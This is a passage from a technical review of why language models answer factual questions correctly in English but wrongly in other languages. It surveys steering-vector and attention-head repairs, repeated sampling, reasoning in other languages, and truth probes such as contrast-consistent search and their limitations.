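Δ^(ℓ) = (1/|*T*|) Σ_{*p* in *T*} *h_p*^(ℓ) − (1/|*C*|) Σ_{*p* in *C*} *h_p*^(ℓ),

that is, the average hidden state when translating minus the average when recalling facts. They added the same vector to the hidden state for every fact prompt, whatever the language, and layer 21 worked best. Among prompts for which the right English answer came first in the middle layers, the share that the model then converted correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. These figures give each language equal weight. Weighting each prompt equally gives a smaller rise, from about 49% to about 69%.

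The second vector is meant to correct failures to retrieve the answer. Putting five solved examples before a question makes the model much better at retrieving answers, so the team averaged the hidden states from such prompts. They then added this average, at double strength, to prompts without examples at layer 3, long before retrieval begins. This recall vector raised the share of non-English prompts with the right English answer in the middle layers from 29.3% to 51.6%, and accuracy from 20.1% to 39.4%. The translation vector alone raised accuracy to 31.5%, and both together raised it to 41.2%. The table breaks the results down by language, in per cent.

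| Language | English answer in middle layers | Of these, converted correctly | Converted correctly with translation vector | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, both vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17.9 | 0.0 | 67.2 | 2.4 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 11.7 | 34.5 | 57.9 | 6.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 19.0 | 40.4 | 69.0 | 10.5 | 29.0 |
| French | 53.6 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 46.0 | 50.5 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 52.8 |

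The score of zero for Chinese is suspicious, because a model that can translate more than half of the answers on request should not fail every time for lack of the right word. The prompts may partly explain it. The model has to give the answer as the next token, so any other reasonable continuation counts as wrong. Translation prompts ask for a single word, so the translation vector may push the model towards one-word answers as well as towards better translation. To the extent that it does, the vector is correcting the form of the reply, and the fact was not lost.

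The recall vector is the same for every prompt, so it can't supply the answer to any particular one, and the facts it brings out must already have been stored in the model. But because it acts at layer 3, it changes the retrieval itself. A right answer after this repair therefore doesn't show that the answer was active when the model got the question wrong, and if anything suggests that it wasn't.

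The recall vector also raised accuracy in English, from 61.3% to 72.2%. The model had therefore stored some facts that it got wrong in English without the vector, and a researcher who relies on a single English prompt will miss facts like these. Leaving the five examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors, so any more elaborate elicitation method would have to beat that baseline.

The repairs also work on other material. On KLAR, the two vectors together improved Llama-3.2-3B in 11 of the 12 languages tested, with gains of 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese. They helped Qwen-2.5-3B in most languages, though it got worse in a few, including Dutch and Vietnamese.

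### Questions that combine two facts

All of these models are small and, by the standards of late 2026, old. Some of the work on larger models uses questions that require two steps. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. In English, the model correctly identified the country as the United States and the capital as Washington. In Italian, it misidentified the country as Canada and then answered "Toronto", although Canada's capital is Ottawa.

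The team traced which components produced each answer, estimating how far the right answer would recover if a component in the Italian run behaved as it had in the English run. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in all four languages they compared. Many of the important neurons (individual units inside a layer) were also shared, including some that respond to the United States in any language. One shared head picked up information from the America neurons in English but from the Canada neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons just as strongly, the Italian answer changed to "Washington".

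Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has the knowledge and only fails to access it. The intervention shows that these neurons help determine the answer, but it is weak evidence that the model knew Faris's citizenship when working in Italian, because the researchers supplied the country. Amplifying neurons for France would presumably have pushed the answer towards Paris, so this kind of elicitation is useful only to someone who already knows which country is correct.

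Their training results are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. They trained only the 40 most important heads, on 2,000 Japanese questions that the model had got right in English and wrong in Japanese. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model left it at 15.2%. But training the "bottom 100" heads, presumably the least important, raised it to 17.6%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on finding the right heads. Even in English, the model began at 23%, so for most of the questions it had no correct English answer to recover.

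In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems and used much larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They kept a question in a given language only if the model could answer both halves in that language. For example, one question was about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, so the model had to know that Laver is from Australia and that the capital of Australia is Canberra. They also dropped questions that the model could answer from an incomplete prompt. They always used the English spelling for the person or thing in the question, so the model didn't have to recognize a name in an unfamiliar script.

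They then looked for attention heads that matter when the model has to work out the intermediate step, "Australia", but not when the question supplies it. They found 70 heads that do this in all five languages in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model. On questions that a model got right in English and wrong in Korean, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, they doubled the output of these heads. This corrected 45% of the errors in Llama, averaged over the four languages, and 25% in Qwen. The share corrected ranged from 12% for Qwen in Japanese to 52% for Llama in Japanese.

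Doubling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected 10% and 5%. This shows that some wrong answers are so unstable that almost any disturbance can change them, and such answers may well vary from run to run without any intervention. Doubling the selected heads corrected about 35 percentage points more than this in Llama and about 20 more in Qwen, which is good evidence that those heads do something specific. Unlike the amplified America neurons, they carry whatever country the model itself has computed, so doubling them doesn't supply the answer.

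It is less clear why the repair works. Kim and colleagues suggest that the heads carry too little weight when the model fails. But the heads' output was about as strong in failed runs as in successful ones, to within 1%, and the team left checking whether "Australia" is readable in the failed runs to future work. These errors are also hard to classify as either late loss or non-retrieval, because the model may have "Australia" active and never reach "Canberra". A probe for the final answer would then find nothing, even though the model had completed the first step. Single facts are therefore cleaner test cases.

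### Differences that are not errors

Steering can also change answers that were not wrong. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, steered in the opposite direction from the other studies, trying to make Google's Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions have more than one defensible answer. For example, a person with two citizenships may count mainly as German in one language and American in another. Across four models, answers differed between languages most for people's occupations and cities of origin, and least for capitals.

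Manev built steering vectors from pairs of answers, one the model preferred in English and one it preferred in the other language. In eight of nine comparisons, steering brought the English answers closer to those in the other language. But it did considerable harm on ordinary facts that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved answers further from the Bulgarian ones for 182 subjects and closer for only 36. Asking the model to answer from the point of view of someone from the other country worked better overall and disturbed ordinary facts much less.

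The study provides little evidence about late loss, since a model that prefers one defensible answer in English and another in Bulgarian hasn't lost a right answer. It does show that a test set should leave out questions with several acceptable answers, because a method could otherwise score well by shifting the model's preferences. The damage to answers about ordinary facts is also a reason to test any repair on questions that the model already answers correctly.

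### Choosing cases for methods that read hidden states

By the estimate above, between 22% and 43% of Llama-3.2-3B's English-only cases are late-loss cases. A probe that recovers the right answer in 20% of the English-only cases could therefore be finding nearly all the answers available to it or less than half of them. Without sorting the cases first, a researcher couldn't tell an excellent probe from a mediocre one. This problem has less effect on prompting and other methods that can also recover inactive facts.

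Sorting the cases by whether the right English answer shows up in the logit lens, though the obvious method, could misclassify some of them. "Ottawa" might appear in the middle layers because the model has retrieved it as the answer, or merely because the word often occurs near "Canada" and "capital", in which case the later layers may not use it. Sorting this way would also favour any method that resembles the lens, since the set would consist of the cases where such methods work.

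A repair that succeeds without supplying facts of its own also shows that the hidden states contain enough information to produce the right answer in the target language. The later the repair acts, the more we learn about the original run. The linear shortcut is especially informative because it replaces the last layers and uses only the hidden state at the final position. After the translation vector is added, the later layers still run and can draw on earlier positions in the text, so the model might retrieve the answer only then.

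A researcher could therefore fit a shortcut for each language and treat the English-only errors it corrects as late-loss cases. Nobody seems to have used the shortcut this way. It would miss some cases, since a linear formula is a crude substitute for the layers it replaces, so failing to correct an error would not be enough to classify that error as non-retrieval. The non-retrieval group could instead consist of errors that the recall vector corrects but that neither the shortcut nor the lens picks up. Many facts would fall into neither group, but with thousands of candidates per model, a researcher could leave them out and still have enough to work with.

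The facts that remain may still be unusual. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses facts that a model answers differently in different languages to find where the model stores them. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.) The paper argues that these are the facts whose storage is brittle enough to trace to a few components. If that is right, a method that works well on these facts might do worse on knowledge spread more widely through the model.

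## Whether the answer is missing, blocked or unsteady

A model may get a fact right in English but wrong in another language, such as Chinese, for three main reasons. The fact may be missing in Chinese, because training tied it to English words and nothing in a Chinese question leads the model to it. Access may be blocked, so that a route from the Chinese question to the fact exists but fails along the way, for instance when the model misreads a name or can't turn "Ottawa" into Chinese. Or the model may be unsteady, leaning towards the right answer in Chinese but so weakly that any single answer is often wrong.

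Asking the same question many times helps identify unsteady facts. A model asked 100 times in Chinese for the capital of Canada might answer "Ottawa" 40 times and name four other Canadian cities 15 times each. Its most common answer is then right, even though most of its answers are wrong. If it instead answers "Toronto" 70 times and "Ottawa" 10 times, asking more times only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

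Missing and blocked facts are harder to tell apart, because both can produce either a fixed wrong answer or scattered guesses. One sign that a fact is blocked is that the model answers correctly after an intervention that encourages factual recall in general but carries no information about the particular answer. The recall vector of Lu and colleagues was one such intervention.

Models lack some facts in every language. Romanou and colleagues identified regional questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either English or the original language. These questions were concentrated in particular countries. A test of elicitation methods should exclude them, because the wrong answers come from missing knowledge.

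### The case for language barriers

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that language keeps models from using knowledge they have, in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They noticed that models which translated well between English and four other European languages still did worse on factual questions outside English. A model that answers correctly in French may have learned the fact in French, so an all-French test can't show whether it carries facts across languages. They therefore translated each question and each option in MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, into a language chosen separately at random from the five. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%, and the other 14 models also did worse.

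Part of this drop came from the models avoiding the option that looked foreign, not from a lack of knowledge. They scored lowest when only the right option was in another language, and higher than on all-English questions when only a wrong option was. Five worked examples in the same mixture of languages raised GPT-4's score to 77.7%, which suggests that it had most of the knowledge and that the format caused some of its errors.

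The team also trained models, in English only, on facts about 200 invented authors, which no model could have known before. After this training, the models scored best when asked in English. But they also tended to reply in English whatever the language of the question, so the team scored every reply by its word overlap with the English reference answer, and a correct reply in French would have scored badly.

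Another of their experiments suggests that the barrier is partly one of access. They trained models on general Wikipedia text, translated piece by piece into a mixture of languages, and then gave them a quiz about Harry Potter. The text apparently contained nothing about Harry Potter, but scores rose in several languages, so the models must already have had the facts. But scores also rose in English, so some of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at quizzes.

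There is stronger evidence that facts can be missing in a language. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models from scratch and slipped 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as that Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted

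accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the model read the fact in languages A and B. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the value of one reading in language B for answering questions in language A, compared with a reading in A itself.

For a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, the ratio was 0.9%, averaged over both directions. Training on a fact 1,000 times in one language had about the same effect as training on it nine times in the other. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

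To find the cause, the team trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token IDs, so that "dog" in one copy and "dog" in the other were unrelated symbols. Grammar, culture and spelling were identical, but hardly anything transferred, even at 7 billion parameters. When they forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their embedding values, the ratio rose to 82.7%. Separate vocabularies are enough to prevent most facts from transferring. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary during training raised the English–Arabic ratio to as much as 12.6%.

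Oji and colleagues also found very limited transfer from English to Persian when they removed all mentions of the facts' subjects from the Persian text and used plausible wrong answers. But all these models are small, and Gaber and colleagues tested theirs right after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to have such strict barriers, since it transfers 77% of the ECLeKTic facts it gets right in the source language. A reasonable guess is that missing facts are common in small models, and that in large models they are mostly facts that appeared rarely in the training data and in only one language.

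### Errors that scatter around the right answer

Piratla and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed barriers for what is mostly unsteadiness. They describe a model's answers with a list of scores z, one for each possible answer, and a scale α. The model multiplies the scores by α and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the scaled score. A large α concentrates the probability on the top answer, while a small one spreads it out. In the source language the probabilities are

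softmax(α_s z_s).

In the target language, there are two possibilities:

softmax(α_t z_s) if the error is unbiased,

softmax(α_t z_b) if the error is biased.

With an unbiased error, the model ranks the answers as it does in the source language but is less sure of them. With a biased error, a different answer has the highest score in z_b. Missing and blocked facts would both normally count as biased errors. The team set out to estimate π, the share of examples that are unbiased.

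An unbiased error can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 95% of the time in English and divides the other 5% equally among 100 wrong answers. The right answer is then 1,900 times as likely as any particular wrong one. Halving the scale of the logits reduces that ratio to its square root, about 44. The model now gives the right answer only 30% of the time, but it gives each wrong one only 0.7% of the time, so the most common answer in ten or twenty samples would usually be right.

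The test takes the most common of many answers in each language. If errors are unbiased, this should bring the source and target languages closer together. If errors are biased, the vote settles on different answers in the two languages, and they agree less as the number of answers grows.

Their main example of an unbiased error is the question of when Kreeda Bharti was founded. The right year is 1992, and at the normal setting Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. An average this close may not show that the model knows the date, because someone who knew only that Kreeda Bharti is a modern Indian organisation might also produce guesses that average about 1990.

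When the researchers turned off the randomness, so that the model always chose the most probable token, it answered 1986 every time. If 1992 were the most probable answer, but with too low a probability, this setting should have produced it. Piratla and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a distortion that the setting introduces. That is plausible, because the model reasons before answering, and choosing the most probable token at each step need not lead to the most probable answer. But it is also possible that 1992 was never the most probable answer.

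Their other example of this kind is better evidence of partial knowledge. The model was asked what year Lake Fucino was declared drained, and its answers averaged 1875, with a spread of five years. The correct year is 1878. Hardly anyone would get that close by guessing, but the average is still wrong, so the model seems to have known roughly when it happened without being able to give the exact year.

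### What the 90% estimate measures

The team estimates that about 90% of examples in ECLeKTic are unbiased, across five models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected ten answers per question in each language and converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be close to those of texts with similar meanings. For each question, they measured the distance between the average embedding of the source-language answers and the average over all eleven target languages. They counted a question as unbiased if this distance was within the range typical of answers that a judge had marked correct.

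The distance fell steadily as they averaged more answers, but this would happen with biased errors too. Suppose the answers in the two languages centre on embeddings μ_s and μ_t, with variances v_s and v_t. The expected squared distance between averages of n independent answers in each is

‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + (v_s + v_t)/n.

The second term shrinks as n grows, whether or not the first is zero, so the fall in distance shows only that answers vary. The evidence about bias is the distance that remains after ten answers, and it is informative only if the embeddings separate right answers from wrong ones.

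The distances between embeddings may not reveal when a model's answers differ. The team found that the two directions of greatest variation in the embeddings often reflected the answer's script, and it used the third and fourth to plot meaning. The distances include all of these directions, so the difference between two years or two surnames may be too small to detect next to the difference between Hindi and Latin letters. Averaging over eleven languages also hides failures in a single language. If a model answers correctly in ten languages and is always wrong in Hebrew, the average moves only an eleventh of the way toward the Hebrew answers.

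The 90% is also a share of all examples, including those the model gets right in every language. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in the source language for 59.9% of question and target-language pairs, and in both languages for 40.2%, so it was right only in the source language for about 20%. If the biased 10% all fell among these, about half of the language-divergent facts would be biased. This comparison is rough because the 90% counts questions, not pairs, but it shows that the figure doesn't rule out frequent bias among language-divergent facts.

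The second estimate, 95%, comes from MMLU questions with options in mixed languages. The team compared the model's most common choice in the original and mixed versions. When the choices differed, they counted only the difference in the original top choice's probability between the two versions, not a full mismatch. For example, if a model chose Paris 70% of the time in English but 30% in the mixed version, where it preferred Rome, that would count as 0.4 of a mismatch. If every mismatch were that size, a total of 5% would mean that the top answer had changed in 12.5% of the examples.

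Questions that ask for a year don't need embeddings, since a program can compare the years directly. On these questions, accuracy in the target languages rose as the team combined more answers, until the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. There are only about 70 such questions, though, so the margin of error on source-language accuracy alone is about 12 points. Agreement between languages also rose with the model's confidence in the source language, as the theory predicts. But a model is probably most confident about facts that appeared often in its training data, and those facts are more likely to have appeared there in other languages too.

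Piratla and colleagues make a good case that unsteadiness is common in strong models and that earlier work neglected it, but they don't show that it accounts for 90% of the errors.

### Extra translations and borrowed names

Two of their other experiments raise accuracy in the target language by changing the question. In the first, they placed translations into other languages next to the original question, leaving out any in the source language's script to avoid revealing the source wording. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model was right in both the source and the target language, with these added translations and when asked to translate the question into English first.

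| Model | Question alone | Translated into English first | With five translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 54.7 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 27.9 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 35.7 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the translations narrowed the gap between source and target accuracy from 10.9 points to 3.1. The translations came from the benchmark, so someone with a new question wouldn't have them.

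Piratla and colleagues treat this as another way of averaging out noise. It may also unblock an answer by giving the model a second spelling of a name that it couldn't read in the first. But on facts from Hebrew and Indonesian articles, each asked in the other language, five translations lowered GPT-5's score from 46.6% to 31.0%. This subset is small, but simply averaging unbiased errors shouldn't lower the score.

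In the second experiment, they asked the question in the target language but kept the names as written in the source language. For Gemini 2.0 models, this closed 60% to 70% of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. So most of the gap in ECLeKTic comes from names, as in the Dijon example.

A borrowed name could help under any of the three explanations. It could lead the model back to the tokens under which it learned the fact, get past a misreading, or make the model more certain. The team did find evidence against missing facts. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, an Indian hill, in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. More generally, the number of languages in which a name appears hardly predicted the number in which the model answered correctly.

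### Failures of recall within one language

Models also fail to recall stored facts when the language doesn't change. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models have stored nearly all the facts in the study's set but can't directly recall roughly 30% of them. Even when the models reasoned before answering, they couldn't recall 11–12%.

A model counts as recalling a fact only if it answers each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions reverse the fact, giving the Boardwalk club and asking for Oasis. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when judged on the forward questions alone, and 74% on the reverse questions. With multiple-choice options, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones, so the models recognised answers that they couldn't produce.

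Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and a far smaller share of those they hadn't encoded. Reasoning also made their answers more consistent, so the gain didn't come from trying a wider range of answers.

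This matters for language-divergent facts because a Hebrew question about an Indian sports organisation asks for a rare fact in an unfamiliar form. A model could fail on it for the same reason it fails on the reverse question about Oasis, with no barrier specific to Hebrew. The study didn't compare languages, so it can't show how often this happens.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied where such failures begin by starting the replies of 16 open models with the first token of the right answer and letting the models finish. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. It also raised accuracy in all seven languages of a multilingual set.

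The team itself raises the objection that the cue supplies information. A model can guess Paris if it is told that the city that hosted the 1900 Olympics starts with "P". The results by language fit this objection. For Llama 3.1 70B, the cue raised accuracy by 20 points in English but only 9 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter and reveals less of the answer.

To test the objection, the team paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and gave each question both the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had given them, and used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's likely candidates. The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. If a model always prefers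 the right start when it recognises it and otherwise picks at random, it recognised 20% to 33% of the right starts. So some of the corrections reflect real knowledge, but probably not most of those in this group.

The models could rarely use this knowledge unaided. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and pick the continuation it was most confident in, its own wrong answer usually had the highest confidence. In 57% of its original errors, the right start wasn't among the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Errors like these are not unsteady, since the model favours a particular wrong answer.

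A researcher could apply the same method to language-divergent facts by comparing how much a Korean cue helps on facts the model gets right in English with how much it helps on facts the model gets wrong in English. If the cue helps equally on both, it is mainly supplying information. If it helps much more on the facts the model gets right in English, that is evidence that the cue brings out something the model has stored.

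### Reasoning through another language

Diskind and colleagues had models reason in other languages before answering. They used two sets of questions, ECLeKTic and CLIKE. The facts in CLIKE also appear in the Wikipedia of the question's language. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the model does before answering | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Reasons in the language of the question | 44.6 | 62.1 |
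| Reasons in English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Considers where the fact comes from, then reasons in a language it chooses | 53.1 | 70.4 |

Going through English adds 9–12 points, and letting the model choose the language adds 15–16. The gains are about as large on CLIKE as on ECLeKTic, even though the CLIKE facts were available in the language of the question. This counts against the view that facts are mostly missing.

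English is not always the best language to reason in. One model was asked in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. When it had to reason in English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, an obvious guess. When it could choose the language, it switched to Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata. Telling the model the source language gave 51.0% on ECLeKTic, and letting it choose a language after thinking about the fact's origin did slightly better.

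The team also computed an upper bound by counting a question as solved if any of 13 attempts in different languages contained the right answer. On ECLeKTic this gave 79.3%, more than twice the accuracy of direct answers. They warn that this bound may be too optimistic, since more attempts mean more chances to be right even if the attempts differ only at random. For example, a model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 75% chance of being right at least once in 13 independent attempts. Thirteen attempts in the language of the question already reached 71.6%, so 33 of the 41 points between direct answering and the bound came without changing the language.

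A vote is a fairer measure of repeated asking, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't pick out the one correct attempt. On CLIKE, a majority vote over 13 attempts in the question's own language reached 61.2% accuracy, slightly below the 62.1% for a single attempt, and another way of combining the attempts reached 64.0%. If most errors were unsteady, voting should have helped far more. Repeated asking helped more on ECLeKTic, where a selection step that could also favour a less common answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 50.6%.

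For 31.5% of the Japanese CLIKE questions, none of 13 attempts at reasoning in Japanese produced the right answer. With one attempt in each of 13 languages, this share fell to 13.8%. In English, it fell only from 16.0% to 12.8%. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, since attempts in different languages probably vary more. But it seems likely that for about one in six of the Japanese questions, the model had the answer and could hardly ever reach it by reasoning in Japanese.

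### Reconciling the large and small models

These results seem hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' finding that 78% of Llama-3.2-3B's errors had no readable English answer in the middle layers. If nine in ten examples are unbiased, the right answer should usually be somewhere in the model.

Part of the conflict arises because the 78% is a share of errors, while the 90% is a share of all examples, including right answers. Model size must matter too. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had not encoded 85% of their facts, compared with 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. A model with 3 billion parameters probably lacks many facts that Gemini and GPT-5 have stored.

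When a model answers without reasoning first, its hidden states at the end of the question are practically the same on every run, and chance enters only when it samples a token. If the right answer has a probability of 30%, it will rank near the top in the last layer every time. But Lu and colleagues counted an English answer only if it ranked first at one particular layer. They would have recorded an answer in second or third place as absent, so some of their 78% could be unsteady facts.

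When a model reasons before answering, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the Kreeda Bharti question, each run produces different text and therefore different hidden states. The fact may then be active in some runs but not others. If so, both descriptions are correct. The model tends towards the right answer over many runs, but in a run that goes wrong, the hidden states may not contain that answer for a logit lens to find.

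The late-layer errors that von Rad and colleagues describe are a different case, in which the fact is blocked but can be read with a lens. In two examples from before their consistency training, the English word for the right answer ranked high in the later layers, while its equivalent in the target language stayed far down the list. Sampling more answers wouldn't help much there, because the target-language word has almost no probability.

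A single experiment could test whether the answer is missing, blocked or unsteady. A researcher would take an open model of 30 to 70 billion parameters, ask each question many times in the target language, and separate the facts that a vote across the answers recovers from those with a stable wrong answer. The researcher would then record how high the right answer ranks at every layer in each group. No published study appears to have done this for language-divergent facts.

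### The cases that survive repeated asking

Unsteady facts are the least useful for testing elicitation methods. If asking the question ten more times in Chinese and taking the most common answer produces "Ottawa", a probe or steering vector that also produces it has achieved no more than repeated asking would. A sophisticated method should therefore have to beat voting, reasoning in the target language, and reasoning in a language the model chooses.

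When the test uses facts the model gets right only in English, asking in English succeeds by construction, so no other method can do much better. Anyone who only wanted to know the capital of Canada would ask in English. A more elaborate method is useful only when nobody knows which question would work, so the test has to imitate that situation by withholding the English question from the method. Having the model translate the question itself is a fair comparison, because going through English and back can also make answers worse, as it did for LLaMA2 on the KLAR facts.

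The rule of at most one right answer in ten lets through some unsteady facts. A fact that the model gets right 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of passing. Asking another 20 times and allowing at most two right answers lowers the chance of passing both rounds to about 0.5%. Among facts that the model gets right only 5% of the time, 92% of those that passed the first round also pass the second.

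Stricter selection also lets bad translations through. When Piratla and colleagues checked a few of the examples that still looked biased after voting, they found translation errors. The Chinese version of one question translated the name of the Rock Basement festival as "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once it had the proper name. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports similar errors in a set of human-translated mathematics problems. In one, the English text discounts every second glass, but the German discounts every additional glass, so a model that reads the German correctly always gets the wrong answer.

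Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate facts have a faulty translation, and repeated asking removes 600 others because their answers are unsteady. The faulty translations then make up 12.5% of what remains instead of 5%. An elicitation method shouldn't be expected to recover the reference answer from a question that asks for something else, so these cases would make every method look worse than it is. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, the researchers retranslated any question that most of the strong models got wrong. This check is sensible for facts too, but it can't catch every error. One of their problems had "Thursday" where the original had "Tuesday", and they found the mistake only by reading the problem.

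## Reading the answer from hidden states with probes

Even if a model always answers "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the right answer, "Ottawa", may be recoverable from its hidden states. The usual tool for this is a truth probe, a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones.

### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Lyon is in France" and the same sentence with the wrong country. The model processes each statement, and the researcher saves the hidden state at the last token in one layer. The researcher then trains a linear probe on these hidden states to output values close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The trained probe can score any new statement. To answer a question, the researcher writes one statement per candidate answer, such as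 "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "The capital of Canada is Toronto", and picks the one with the highest score.

Most studies measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern in almost anything, so researchers need to check whether the truth signal is in the model or only in the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four kinds of probe on statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the team replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the signal comes from the model's training.

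However, the signal is clearer in some models than in others. The same team trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions, such as the claim that Lyon is not in France. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the probes beat chance for all six topics. On Llama-2-7B, the model in the Canada example, they failed for all six. Its hidden states clearly separated true statements from false ones on only one topic, the translation of Spanish words into English. If a truth probe found no signal on the Canada question, the cause might therefore be Llama-2-7B rather than the use of Chinese.

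Probes also tend to learn the peculiarities of their training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for measuring truthfulness. The probe was right 82% of the time on new questions from that set but only 54% on eight other data sets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct gave 63%. Training on more than 40 data sets raised the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of task to about 70%, and the variety of data mattered much more than the amount. A probe trained only on facts about capitals might therefore fail on facts about record labels, even within one language.

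### Searching for truth without labels

Labelled statements about capitals are easy to find, but Christiano and colleagues were worried about questions that no human can label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, a property that few other things a model represents seemed likely to share.

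Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then assigns each copy a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises

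*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²,

averaged over all the questions. The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises hedging. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 to both is perfectly consistent but has a loss of 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the team reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

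Across five models and ten data sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias towards one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In the experiment closest to eliciting latent knowledge, the team started the prompt with wrongly answered questions to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

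Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the consistency loss without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a river, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, so this probe would score as well as a perfect truth probe. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it, so the team also ran experiments.

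They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film. These probes are much like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator, which reports what a person would believe.

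Language could well be the most prominent feature in a data set that mixes Chinese and English questions. It affects every token, whereas *Banana* and *Shed* were only single words. A CCS probe trained on such a mixture might sort the questions by language and have a very low loss.

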